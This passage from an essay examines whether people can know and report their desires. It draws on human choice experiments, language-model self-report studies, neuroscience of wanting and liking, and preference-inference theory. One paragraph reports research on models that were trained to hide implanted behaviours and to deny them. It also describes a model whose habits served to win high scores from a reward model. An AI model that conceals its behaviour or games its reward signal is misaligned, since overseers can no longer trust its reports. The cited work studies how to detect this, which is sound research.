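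The correlation in the first task was higher than most experts expected. Morris and colleagues described the task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three of them made. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32. The experts were much more accurate about the shortcuts, predicting that 36% of people would report all three correctly.

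Morris and colleagues' participants were much more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, probably in large part because the tasks differed. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes in a table, made participants wait seven seconds before each choice, and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The participants then reported on those same attributes. Nobody asked whether a home's position on the screen had influenced them. A person might know very well how much weight they give to size and still have no idea that they favour whatever is on the right. Anna could likewise judge accurately how much salary matters to her but misjudge how much the recruiter's charm does.

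### Doing better than an observer

Two of the five studies tested for privileged access much as Nisbett and Wilson had recommended. Each observer saw all the choices of one earlier participant and tried to work out that person's weights and shortcuts. The researchers paid the observers, but not the original participants, for accuracy. The observers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did better. Their average correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films. Their reports also explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes, and about five times as much for films.

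This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that an informed observer doesn't. That knowledge might not come from introspection. A participant may be relying on memories of house-hunting, or on a theory about herself, such as that she would hate a small home. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled the chooser in age, race and similar respects also had no advantage. The researchers acknowledge that neither finding rules out a theory peculiar to one person.

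Even if the advantage comes from introspection, it doesn't show that people have a separate component for reporting desires. A monitoring mechanism would give participants an advantage over observers, but Carruthers would also expect them to have an advantage, because a participant who thinks "too small" or feels her spirits sink at a picture of the kitchen has evidence that the observer never sees. The transparency method would give her an advantage too. When she rates the importance of size, she can consider afresh how much it matters in a home, and her answer will tend to match her choices because the same evaluations guide both. And a participant who decided early on to pick the larger home every time only has to remember that rule to know that size mattered to her choices.

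The fitted weights could still help to test whether knowing what one wants is a separate faculty. Sternberg's method requires a measure of desire that does not depend on people's reports, and the weights provide one for choices of this narrow kind. Morris and colleagues suggest guiding people to attend to their own thinking while they choose. If this made people's reports more accurate without changing their fitted weights, it would supply half of the pattern that Sternberg looks for. The other half would require something that changed the weights without changing the accuracy of the reports. Morris and colleagues also suggest influencing choices with subtle visual cues and testing whether people can report the change. If people could, their success would be hard to explain by memories or theories about themselves.

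A weight from one of these tasks is also far from a full measure of what a person values, because it only describes how an attribute affected choices among a particular set of options. If all the homes had been spacious, someone who cares about having enough room might have given size almost no weight. When little depends on the answer, someone might also choose by size because it is quick. The researchers note that people may use different weights in real life, where choices rarely come as tables and people may not want to admit to social biases. Participants also reported on choices they had already made, so the results don't directly show how well people know what they want now.

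Anna's choice differs in these respects. A hundred comparisons between job advertisements might show that she weights salary at 0.6 and location at 0.2, and she might report both weights accurately. But we couldn't tell from either weight whether she wants to leave her father, or whether she would like to care less about money.

### Language models with known preferences

Researchers can give a language model something like a desire of known strength and then ask the model about it, which they can't do with a person. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) further trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. One prompt told the model to imagine that it was Macbeth, shopping for a flat. Each character had five random weights, between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height. The training data included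 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

After training, the researchers estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and asked the models to report them. They asked in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their own earlier answers. The correlations between reported and estimated weights were 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations were close to zero for versions without this training, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense about flats. When the researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

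These reports are fairly accurate, but it's harder to say whether they show privileged access. An observer who had seen all the choices could also have estimated the weights, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't compare the models with such an observer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. According to Plunkett and colleagues, Binder and others found that a suitably trained model predicted its own answers better than another model could. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'.

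Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access wouldn't be enough to show introspection, since the reports in Plunkett's experiment might reflect stored self-knowledge. Training on Macbeth's choices could have taught the model a fact about Macbeth's tastes as well as the disposition to choose as he would. Similarly, Anna might remember that she is the adventurous type without checking what she wants today.

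An accurate report may not depend on the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small language models to report the activity of individual artificial neurons. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers changed a neuron's activity directly, the reports often did not change. The models had learned to use other signals that normally accompanied the neuron's activity. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. Training that included such interventions made the reports depend on the neuron itself.

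This matters for the specificity test because a report can be right nearly every time and still fail it. If Anna's yes depended only on how adventurous she thinks she is, it would be accurate as long as her self-image matched her desires. To find out whether her answer depends on the desire itself, someone would have to change the desire without changing her self-image. Researchers can make this kind of isolated change to a neuron in a model, but they have no comparably precise way to change one of Anna's desires.

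### Choosing and reporting inside the model

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on characters' preferences with open models, whose internal workings they could examine and alter. For each character they compared three lists of five weights: the target weights p, the weights p̂ that best fitted the model's choices, and the weights p̃ that the model reported. They defined two measures:

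- decision performance = corr(p̂, p), or how closely the model's choices follow the target weights
- faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃), or how closely its reports match its choices

A model that had learned the wrong preferences could therefore still be faithful, so long as its reports matched what it actually chose.

The largest model trained, Qwen3-32B, learned to make good choices before it could report accurately. Partway through training, its decision performance was 0.82 but its faithfulness was only about 0.25. Later these rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although it was trained only on choices. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting.

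The model processes text through a series of layers, and to see what had changed, the researchers removed what it had learned one layer at a time. In the later, faithful version, the learned preferences took effect five or six layers earlier than in the unfaithful one. The researchers suggest that the model already had ways of putting information into words, but that these could use a preference only if it was stored in an early enough layer. They tested this on a smaller, 40-layer model that hadn't learned to report accurately. Its reports became markedly more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

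They then compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one, the "faithful" model, reported them accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained material contributed to choosing and to reporting. These two patterns were more similar in the faithful models, which averaged 0.34 on a measure where 1 means identical, than in the unfaithful ones, which averaged 0.08. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Faithful models needed 8–12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover a given share of the effect. But the similarity scores for the two groups overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are unfaithful.

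These experiments show that a system can come to report its preferences accurately without training that builds a new circuit for doing so. In the faithful models, choosing and reporting relied on much of the same learned material. This doesn't rule out a distinct reporting circuit, because the model may already have had one that could read the new preferences once they were in the right place. Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism would also read the same representation that guides choice. To find out whether accurate reports require a distinct circuit, researchers would have to look for parts of the model whose removal spoils its reports about preferences but leaves its choices and its other reports intact.

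The unfaithful version of Qwen3-32B also complicates the dissociation test. It chose well but reported its preferences badly, which in a patient might look like damage to a reporting component. On Atkinson and colleagues' explanation, though, whatever produces reports was intact, but the preferences were stored where it couldn't use them. Someone who chose consistently but couldn't say what she wanted might have a similar problem, so even finding the patient researchers have been looking for wouldn't by itself settle whether knowing what one wants is a separate faculty.

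Anthropic, an AI company, has built something closer to an added reporting component. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a model, each to show a different known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single add-on, called an adapter, that made all the copies describe their own behaviour. The adapter also worked on models it hadn't been trained with. In a test on 56 models that had hidden behaviours and had been trained not to admit them, it got at least some correct descriptions from 50.

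The behaviour is there with or without the adapter, so a model can fail to report a behaviour it still has. But the adapter is prone to false positives. When the researchers applied it to models with no implanted behaviour, it tended to produce descriptions of behaviours from its own training. Another model had 52 implanted habits, all of which served to win high scores from a reward model, a system that grades answers during training. The adapter drew out 16 of the habits but never their shared aim. Very small versions of the adapter also worked to some extent, which suggests to Shenoy and colleagues that it mostly brings out an ability the models already had.

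These results extend to people only by analogy. If a network can report its preferences without a mechanism built for that purpose, then people's accurate reports alone are not evidence that people have such a mechanism. Evolution could still have given humans one, and only evidence from humans can show whether it did. A model's weights for Macbeth's flat stay fixed when someone asks about them, whereas Anna's desire may change as she thinks about her answer and may depend on feelings with no known counterpart in the model. The models were also answering for fictional characters, so it is unclear whether a report that Macbeth wants high ceilings resembles Anna saying what she wants or her friend saying it for her.

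## Is there one set of desires to report?

Unlike the strength of the language models' preferences, the strength of Anna's desire to work abroad was not set by researchers. Her yes can be accurate only if there is some fact about what she wants. A separate component for reporting desires would also require her desires to exist in a form it can read.

### Wanting without liking

Anna might look at the job advertisement every evening without enjoying the thought of the work. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review evidence that pursuing something and enjoying it depend on different brain systems. In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Experimenters then destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of rats' brains. The rats never ate, drank or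 pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips like normal rats, and they could still learn to dislike the taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they didn't show more signs of enjoying it. In people, suppressing dopamine reduces how much they say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it.

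Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean this pull towards a reward. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* (2023), ordinary wanting has a goal that the person can state, such as working abroad, while "wanting" is a craving that depends more on cues for a reward. Anna could have one without the other.

People can also be unaware of "wanting". In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users pressed buttons to receive injections. One day, one button delivered only saline and the other a dose of cocaine too low to notice. The users said that both buttons were worthless, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. If a desire is a state that disposes a person to bring something about, they seem to have had a desire that they sincerely denied. However, they often insisted that they had tried both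 buttons equally, so they were wrong about their behaviour too. Their desire may also have been for the button rather than the drug, in which case "I want cocaine" would have misdescribed it.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, doubts that wanting and liking are so distinct. On Rolls's theory, the brain specifies something as a goal only once, and that specification explains both why an animal works for the goal and how the animal feels on getting it. That would be a simple account, but one specification could still feed two systems that damage can separate, as damage seems to have done in the rats.

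Brain imaging in people is consistent with the distinction between wanting and liking but doesn't establish it. In *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026), activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine signals, differed between food offers that participants went on to accept and those they declined. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded most strongly to whether juice arrived. The researchers didn't ask participants how much they liked the juice, so they call it an inference that these responses reflect wanting and liking.

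If a friend asks Anna what she wants, the question could therefore be about what she feels drawn to, what she would enjoy or what goal she has adopted. A component could detect one of these states perfectly and miss the others.

### Several ways to value a bun

Even when we ask only which option Anna favours, her brain may value the options in more than one way. Suppose she passes a bakery on her way home. She has often bought and enjoyed buns there, but this morning she heard that the good baker has left.

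A model-based system uses what Anna knows about the world to work out what would happen if she went in. It can take the news into account immediately. A model-free system instead stores a value learned from past results, without representing why the bakery was good. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) associates the first with deliberate, goal-directed choice and the second with habit. In a simple model-free rule, each new result r changes the stored value V as follows:

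V<sub>new</sub> = V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate. Suppose the old buns were worth 8 and the new ones are worth 2, and α is 0.25. The two systems then give different values until Anna has eaten a good many bad buns:

| | Before the news | After the news | After one new bun | After three new buns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based value | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model-free value | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

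A Pavlovian system responds to cues that have come to predict a reward. The smell of bread might draw Anna towards the door whether or not going in would get her anything she likes. Robinson and Berridge describe a similar tendency in rats, called sign-tracking, to approach a cue that predicts a reward instead of the place where the reward arrives.

Suppose someone asks Anna whether she wants a bun just after she hears the news. A component that reads the model-based value will output "no" and one that reads the model-free value will output "yes", and each answer would be accurate about the value its component read.

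Researchers now dispute parts of this division, especially the model-free system. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three responses was correct for each of two to six items. When there were few items, people avoided repeating their mistakes. With six items, they largely stopped avoiding them, and in two datasets their later mistakes tended to be the ones they had already made more often. A model-free learner should instead become less likely to repeat a response each time it fails.

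The best explanation combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened whatever response a person made, right or wrong. Neither can learn to choose well in the long run on its own, but together they can, because working memory leads people to the right response often enough for it to become a habit. On this account, Anna has no stored value of 8 for the bakery. She goes in partly because she has often gone in before, and "I want a bun" would describe that habit poorly.

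Other work partly supports Collins. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) notes several recent models that replace model-free learning with practice that ignores reward. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) examines choices among four options that gave varying numbers of points. In the model that best described these choices, people replaced the value of the option they chose with its latest reward, as if they had memorised it, but the values of the other options changed gradually.

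*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) also provides evidence that people do learn values automatically. Participants came to value features of their actions that had nothing to do with the rewards, even after instructions explaining this, and earned less money as a result. The tendency was stronger in people with poorer working memory. The broad contrast between flexible planning and a slower, less flexible process has therefore held up better than the claim that the slower process is model-free learning. Robinson and Berridge also think that dividing all reward-seeking into goal-directed action and habit is too simple. Someone may keep pursuing a reward that has lost its value because they still "want" it, and habit can't explain why people with addictions often find ingenious new ways to get drugs.

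Even with several systems, Anna could have one overall desire if they all contributed to a final valuation. *The Neuroscience of Desire* (2011) describes a debate about whether they do, and finds neither side clearly ahead but leans towards a single final valuation. Carruthers likewise treats valence as a common currency for intuitive decisions. If there is a single valuation, a component could read it regardless of how the brain reached it. But if the brain calculates it only when Anna compares options, there may be nothing for the component to read at other times.

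### Dispositions without an item to copy

When Anna isn't thinking about the job, her desire may be only a disposition. Peterson notes that this follows from both action-based and pleasure-based theories of desire. Even a simple disposition depends on the person's beliefs and perhaps on their other desires. Someone who wants a glass of Syrah will look for one only if they believe, for example, that they can get some and that it won't kill them.

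Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that something has a disposition. Gilbert Ryle and other empiricists thought that a soluble object is just one that would dissolve if put in liquid. Realists say that something in the object, such as its crystal structure, makes it soluble. On Ryle's view, Anna's desire isn't an item inside her that a monitoring mechanism could copy. On the realist view, her desire has some physical basis, but that basis might not be a single thing. Her readiness to take the job could come from boredom at her office, stories from friends abroad and a habit of accepting offers. The reply that a mechanism might detect this basis is convincing only if the basis is reasonably compact.

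But people could report their desires accurately without copying them, much as some language models reported Macbeth's tastes after training only on his choices. So if desires are dispositions, that would be a problem for Nichols and Stich's copying device, though not for every account of how people know what they want.

### One plan, two true answers

Byrnes (2023), an AI alignment researcher, proposes in *Valence & Normativity* that one part of the brain produces thoughts while another gives each thought a valence, a single number for how good or bad it seems. A plan with positive valence tends to stay in mind and lead to action, while one with negative valence gives way to another thought. In Byrnes's example, going to the gym may appeal to someone when they think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, but not when they think of the gym as loud, cold and smelly.

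Byrnes suggests that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts:

V(thought) = w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + …,

where v<sub>1</sub> is the valence of one part, w<sub>1</sub> is its weight in the thought, and the weights add up to 1. The formula resembles the one that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices of homes. But their weights described a person's priorities over a whole set of choices, while these depend on what the person is attending to at the moment.

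Suppose living in the new city has a valence of +6 for Anna and leaving her father has a valence of −8. If her friend asks whether she'd like to live there, she may weight the city at 0.8 and her father at 0.2. The plan's valence is then 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, and she says yes. If the friend asks whether she wants to move away from her father, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7. The valence is then −3.8, and she says no. Each answer is true of the plan as she was thinking of it at the time, although taking the job would have the same consequences either way.

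Anna might try to settle this by asking herself what she wants overall. On Byrnes's account, thinking for longer just gives her more thoughts, each with its own valence, and can change the valences of the thoughts she already had. If she keeps switching between the city and her father, the city may become less attractive and leaving less upsetting, because the brain tends to give similar valences to thoughts that often follow one another. A component that read her desire at the start would then give a different report from one that read it at the end.

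Byrnes thinks we should expect people to have inconsistent desires because of how they learn. Byrnes's earlier essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) describes learning as a crude process that edits an agent's desires. When a reward is better or worse than expected, this process adjusts the appeal of whatever the agent happens to be thinking about. If Anna gets good news while reading about the job, working abroad may become more attractive to her just because of the timing. Some processes reduce conflict between desires, but nothing guarantees that the desires will become consistent.

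Anna's answer is also an action, so the thought of giving it has its own valence. Byrnes describes a smoker who dislikes having the urge to smoke. When the smoker says "I'm going to quit", they are thinking mainly about saying it and how it will sound, and the cigarettes they would have to refuse seem remote. Byrnes concludes that self-image affects the goals and values people profess, even sincerely, more than it affects what they do. If Anna likes to see herself as adventurous, she might say yes even if she only weakly wants the job, and her report would fail the specificity test.

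Byrnes supports this with everyday examples and a theory of the brain, not with experiments on self-reports. Morris and colleagues found that people's reports matched their choices of homes quite closely, but few people's self-image depends on how much they care about a home's kitchen. The influence Byrnes describes should be stronger for questions about family, courage or money.

On this model, the valences of the city and of leaving her father could also stay much the same for Anna even if her answers changed with the wording. Someone who asked her about the job in several ways might work out both valences. But Byrnes regards a concept's valence as only a learned rule of thumb. Liking the idea of "abroad" makes plans that involve it more appealing, but it doesn't show whether Anna would want any particular one of them.

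### Rooms with leaky walls

So Anna's desire can affect what she says, what she says can affect how she sees herself, and her self-image can change the desire. These could still be separate things. In 1962 Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts behave almost independently over short periods but influence one another over long ones.

Simon's example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will soon be about equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at one temperature. You can ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next hour. Over a week, the other rooms matter, but you only need to know each room's average temperature.

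Suppose that each time Anna says she wants the job, the gap between the strength of her desire and the strength she claims shrinks by 2%. One answer changes little, but if she keeps giving the same answer to friends and relatives, only 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, of the original gap will remain after 50 answers. Her reports would pass the non-interference test in any one conversation but fail it over a year. An experimenter who studied her for an afternoon could correctly conclude that desiring and reporting were separate processes, while one who followed her for a year could correctly conclude that each had shaped the other.

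A system is nearly decomposable only if the links between its parts are much weaker than the links within them. It is plausible that a desire and the report of it are linked this weakly when Anna has had the desire for years. It is less plausible if she is still making up her mind, since on Moran's view her friend's question can then lead her to form the desire. Byrnes thinks people can switch between two ways of seeing a plan within a second or two. In such cases, there may be no period short enough for the desire and the report to count as separate. To measure the links, researchers could ask some people about a desire often and others rarely, then compare what they choose months later.

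### Do people learn what they value?

People often say that they thought they wanted something but turned out not to. This sounds like correcting a mistake about oneself, but it could also describe a change in desire. If Anna takes a job and hates it, she may have been wrong about wanting it, she may have wanted it and then stopped, or she may only have learned that the job is dull.

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), the AI alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell argue that people do learn about their own values. They propose that the brain models "my values" as a fact and uses its reward signals as evidence about that fact, so people revise their beliefs about what they value much as they revise other beliefs.

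To explain what the beliefs are about, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle. No squirgle exists, but a viewer can discover a scratch on it and predict that a shiny spot will still be there later. The idea of a single object is useful because it gives a short description of many images. In the same way, they say, a person has values to the extent that a consistent set of values gives a short description of their reward signals. They concede that the signals might have no such description. In that case, a sceptic would be right that there was nothing to learn about.

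Their best example is someone who thinks they value power even if gaining it does others some harm. When the chance comes, they feel more squeamish about harming people than they expected. They realise that they would have felt this way at any earlier time, so they have learned something about their values. Ageing and pregnancy are different because they alter the reward signals themselves over a long period, so it makes sense to say that the person's values have changed.

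One way to make this distinction precise is to compare the lengths of two descriptions. Let L(v) be the length of a description of the values v, and L(R | v) the length of whatever else is needed to describe the reward signals R given v. A person's values have changed if it is shorter to describe an earlier set v<sub>1</sub> and a later set v<sub>2</sub>:

L(v<sub>1</sub>) + L(v<sub>2</sub>) + L(R | v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub>) < L(v) + L(R | v).

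Here the last term on the left also has to include when the change happened. A commenter on the essay raised the case of rats that dislike salt until they are short of it. One reply was that, by the essay's standard, the rats' values haven't changed if "keep the body in balance" describes the signals better than a dislike of salt followed by a liking for it.

The standard is harder to apply when people disagree about which signals count. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television whose screen has turned half blue. A viewer would conclude that the set was faulty, not that the squirgle had become a blue square. Byrnes replied in a comment on the essay that some people say they love a drug, while others say it is interfering with their brain. The difference may be whether they like the thought of themselves taking it. Byrnes also described someone whose allergy pill makes them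 more and more tired. At first they blame the pill, but eventually they decide to forget their work and go to sleep. At some point, they have started to treat the tiredness as what they want. This is Byrnes's best example against a clean distinction between signals that count and signals that don't, because the pill has the same kind of effect throughout and only the person's attitude to it changes.

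Byrnes also denies that reflection has to lead people towards a fixed set of values. Reflection differs from mathematics, where the axioms determine which statements follow, however long it takes to find the proofs. When people come to like a certain way of thinking, such as trusting their gut, they reflect differently from then on. Byrnes argues that the values they end up with may depend on the order in which they considered things, or that they may keep returning to earlier views without settling.

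Another commenter's example shows how this could happen. A young child whose friends admire hard work may come to feel good about being dutiful. If the same child's parents had encouraged puzzles, the child might have come to love solving problems instead. I doubt that either version discovered a value that was already there.

Wentworth and Lorell don't need to believe this. At each age, the child's reward signals could still have a pattern that the child can learn about, even if upbringing produced it and later experience will alter it. Byrnes's argument that values needn't converge is mainly about long periods of reflection. The two views conflict directly only if people's values change too quickly for anyone to learn them. That seems unlikely for Anna's wish to be near her father, but it may well be true of her view of a job she first heard about on Tuesday.

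Wentworth later suggested, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), that one can find out what one values by imagining something and noticing how much yearning it produces. This is close to Peterson's appeal to attraction. One of Wentworth's own examples shows how much the result depends on what one imagines. The thought of a mathematical theory of how minds work at first produces a mild "ugh", because Wentworth has tried to create one and failed. The yearning comes only when Wentworth sets those attempts aside and pictures the finished theory. That may be a good way to find out whether Wentworth wants the theory to exist, but someone deciding whether to work on it would also have to consider the failed attempts.

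People care about some things without yearning for them. One reader of Wentworth's essay counted helping sick friends among their values but found the thought of doing a friend's shopping merely annoying. Byrnes gave the opposite kind of example, a 12-year-old girl who is thrilled by a style of clothing that she likes because older teenagers wear it. Wentworth answered that the style is part of her values if it excites her in itself, but not if she is mainly anxious or longing for people to like her. To apply this test, the girl would have to work out what her excitement is about, which on Carruthers's account requires interpretation.

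A division can be real and useful even when its edges are blurred. Simon's rooms have temperatures worth measuring even though heat leaks through the walls. Peterson's man in the desert is drawn to water, would enjoy it and is trying to find some, and he would say he wants it however anyone asked. It hardly matters which of these states his report describes. Anna's answer about the job depends much more on which one she is reporting.

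To find out how many desires are like the man's thirst, researchers could ask people about many options, describing each in several ways, and ask again a few weeks later. If the answers depended mostly on the option, people would have something fairly stable to report, even if nobody could say exactly where a desire ended and self-image began. If the wording mattered as much as the option, the question of what Anna wants would often have no single answer until someone specified how she should think about the option.

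## Can an observer locate the desires and the part that reports them?

Even if there is a single answer to what Anna wants, an AI system meant to serve her would have to infer it mostly from what she does and says. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people choose the best option, or that they make random errors but still choose better options more often. But many human errors are systematic. If someone makes the same mistake every day, a method that allows only for random error will tend to treat the result as something they wanted.

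In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any set of wants if the observer assumes nothing about how rational people are.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

Their model has three parts. A policy, π, is the full mapping from situations to what an agent does. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, and stands in for what the agent wants. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, with whatever biases the agent has. For Anna,

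p(R) = π.

An observer can at best know π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows it perfectly, including what Anna would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer would add nothing. The observer still has to work out p and R from π. This is like learning that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first. It could be 3, −3 or 500, because each of these can be multiplied by some second number to give 12.

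The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores its input and always produces Anna's policy. The pair predicts everything she does, so her behaviour would be the same whether she wanted to work abroad, stay at home or own as many spoons as possible.

An assistant that guessed wrong could do a lot of harm. Its regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved for Anna and the one it did. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. If Anna's behaviour excludes no reward function, the assistant can't rule out that this one is hers.

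### Cake and the wish for less sugar

A man eats a slice of cake and later tells a friend, "I want to eat less sugar." Most people would say he wants to cut down but gave in to temptation. The table shows this reading and four others, each of which predicts that he will eat the cake and say the sentence. The numbers in the table are rewards.

| | Eats the cake | Declines it | Says he wants less sugar | Says he likes his diet | How he chooses |
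|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | highest number, but lowest when food is in front of him |
| Mirror image | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | lowest number, but highest when food is in front of him |
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | always the highest number |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | always the lowest number |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | follows a fixed policy |

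Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate. The maximiser wants to do what he does, and succeeds perfectly. The minimiser has the opposite wants and always does what he wants least. The man with no preferences acts as he does without wanting anything. The mirror image takes the ordinary reading and reverses both the wants and the way he pursues them. This leaves his behaviour unchanged, just as 3 × 4 and (−3) × (−4) give the same product.

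An assistant would treat the man very differently under each of these readings. If he is tempted, it might help by keeping cake out of sight. If he is a maximiser, it should serve him cake and let him keep talking about sugar. If he has no preferences, nothing it does can help him.

The man's telling us which reading is right does not settle the question, because speaking is something he does, so his policy already includes the sentence. The maximiser says it because saying it has a reward of 1, while the man with no preferences says it as a recording would. Adding that he really means it would be another action, and each reading could assign that a suitable number too.

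### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Four of these readings look contrived, and scientists usually reject such explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the man can get his policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a few more lines of program. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself:

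K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c,

where c is a small number. A few lines are also enough to build each degenerate reading from the policy. For the maximiser, the program gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c.

The degenerate readings are therefore within 2c of the simplest possible explanation. The size of c depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that made the ordinary reading very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that c is small in any reasonable language.

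They also argue that the ordinary reading is considerably longer, because it has to describe the man's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe what these people wanted, we would have to know how much of each price came from the digits. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so if the ordinary reading took 100 bits more than the maximiser, it would start out 2<sup>100</sup> times less likely.

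This step is weaker than the others, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. A critic pointed out that the ordinary reading could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If the man's brain contains wants and a process that acts on them, the shortest program for his behaviour might describe both and combine them. A program for the maximiser would then need all of this and a little more. The critic compared this with physics, where we could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, but few people would think the list is simpler.

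Armstrong replied that the ordinary reading has to include both the policy and a complicated account of where the man goes wrong. The degenerate readings need to say almost nothing about errors, since the maximiser never makes one and the minimiser always does the worst thing possible. The ordinary reading must therefore be longer, unless there is a simple way to calculate the man's errors from his policy. Nobody has found one, which is some evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

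Even if the critic is right, an observer can't use simplicity to tell whether the man wants less sugar or more. A program that picks the highest number is about as long as one that picks the lowest, so the mirror image, which reverses both the wants and the planner, has almost the same total length.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Penalising programs that take a long time to run would do little to exclude the reading on which the man has no preferences, because it needs hardly any more computation than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate readings, but someone could then treat the man as having no preferences in some situations and as a maximiser in the rest.

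In physics, it may not matter that two theories make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival that makes exactly the same predictions, and notes that we could use either one to predict. Likewise, an assistant could use any row of the table if it only had to predict the man, but to help him it has to choose one.

### What a report needs before it can help

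Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, express the problem in terms of information. Let H be the amount of uncertainty about something, measured in bits. Since the planner and reward function together determine the policy,

H(R, p) = H(π) + H(R, p | π),

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the whole policy. If the five readings in the table were the only candidates and equally likely, it would be log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits. A *toy model of preference bias and extra information* makes the same calculation for someone pricing chocolate, and argues that more experiments wouldn't provide the missing bits.

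They have to come from normative assumptions, assumptions about a person's values or biases that observation alone can't establish. *Normative assumptions* gives the example of assuming that people's stated regrets are accurate. We might assume that the man wants what he says he wants when he is calm. His sentence then rules out the maximiser and the mirror image, who prefer eating the cake to declining it, and the man with no preferences.

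The minimiser reading is still possible, because a minimiser would also have a higher reward for declining the cake. But suppose the man calmly says that he wants to phone his sister, and then phones her. If he were a minimiser, phoning her would be what he wanted least, so his report would be false. Together, the two reports and the one assumption rule out every reading in the table except the ordinary one.

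The assumption has to specify which reports to trust. In front of the cake, the man might have cried, "I want that so much!" Armstrong imagines an alien who believes that people are sincere when they speak publicly and emotionally, and that their calm private remarks are a social convention. She would conclude that the man wants cake and talks about sugar to be polite. If he calmly explained her mistake, she would take that as politeness too. One reader of this story wasn't sure the alien was wrong, since some people use excitement to say things they would otherwise hold back.

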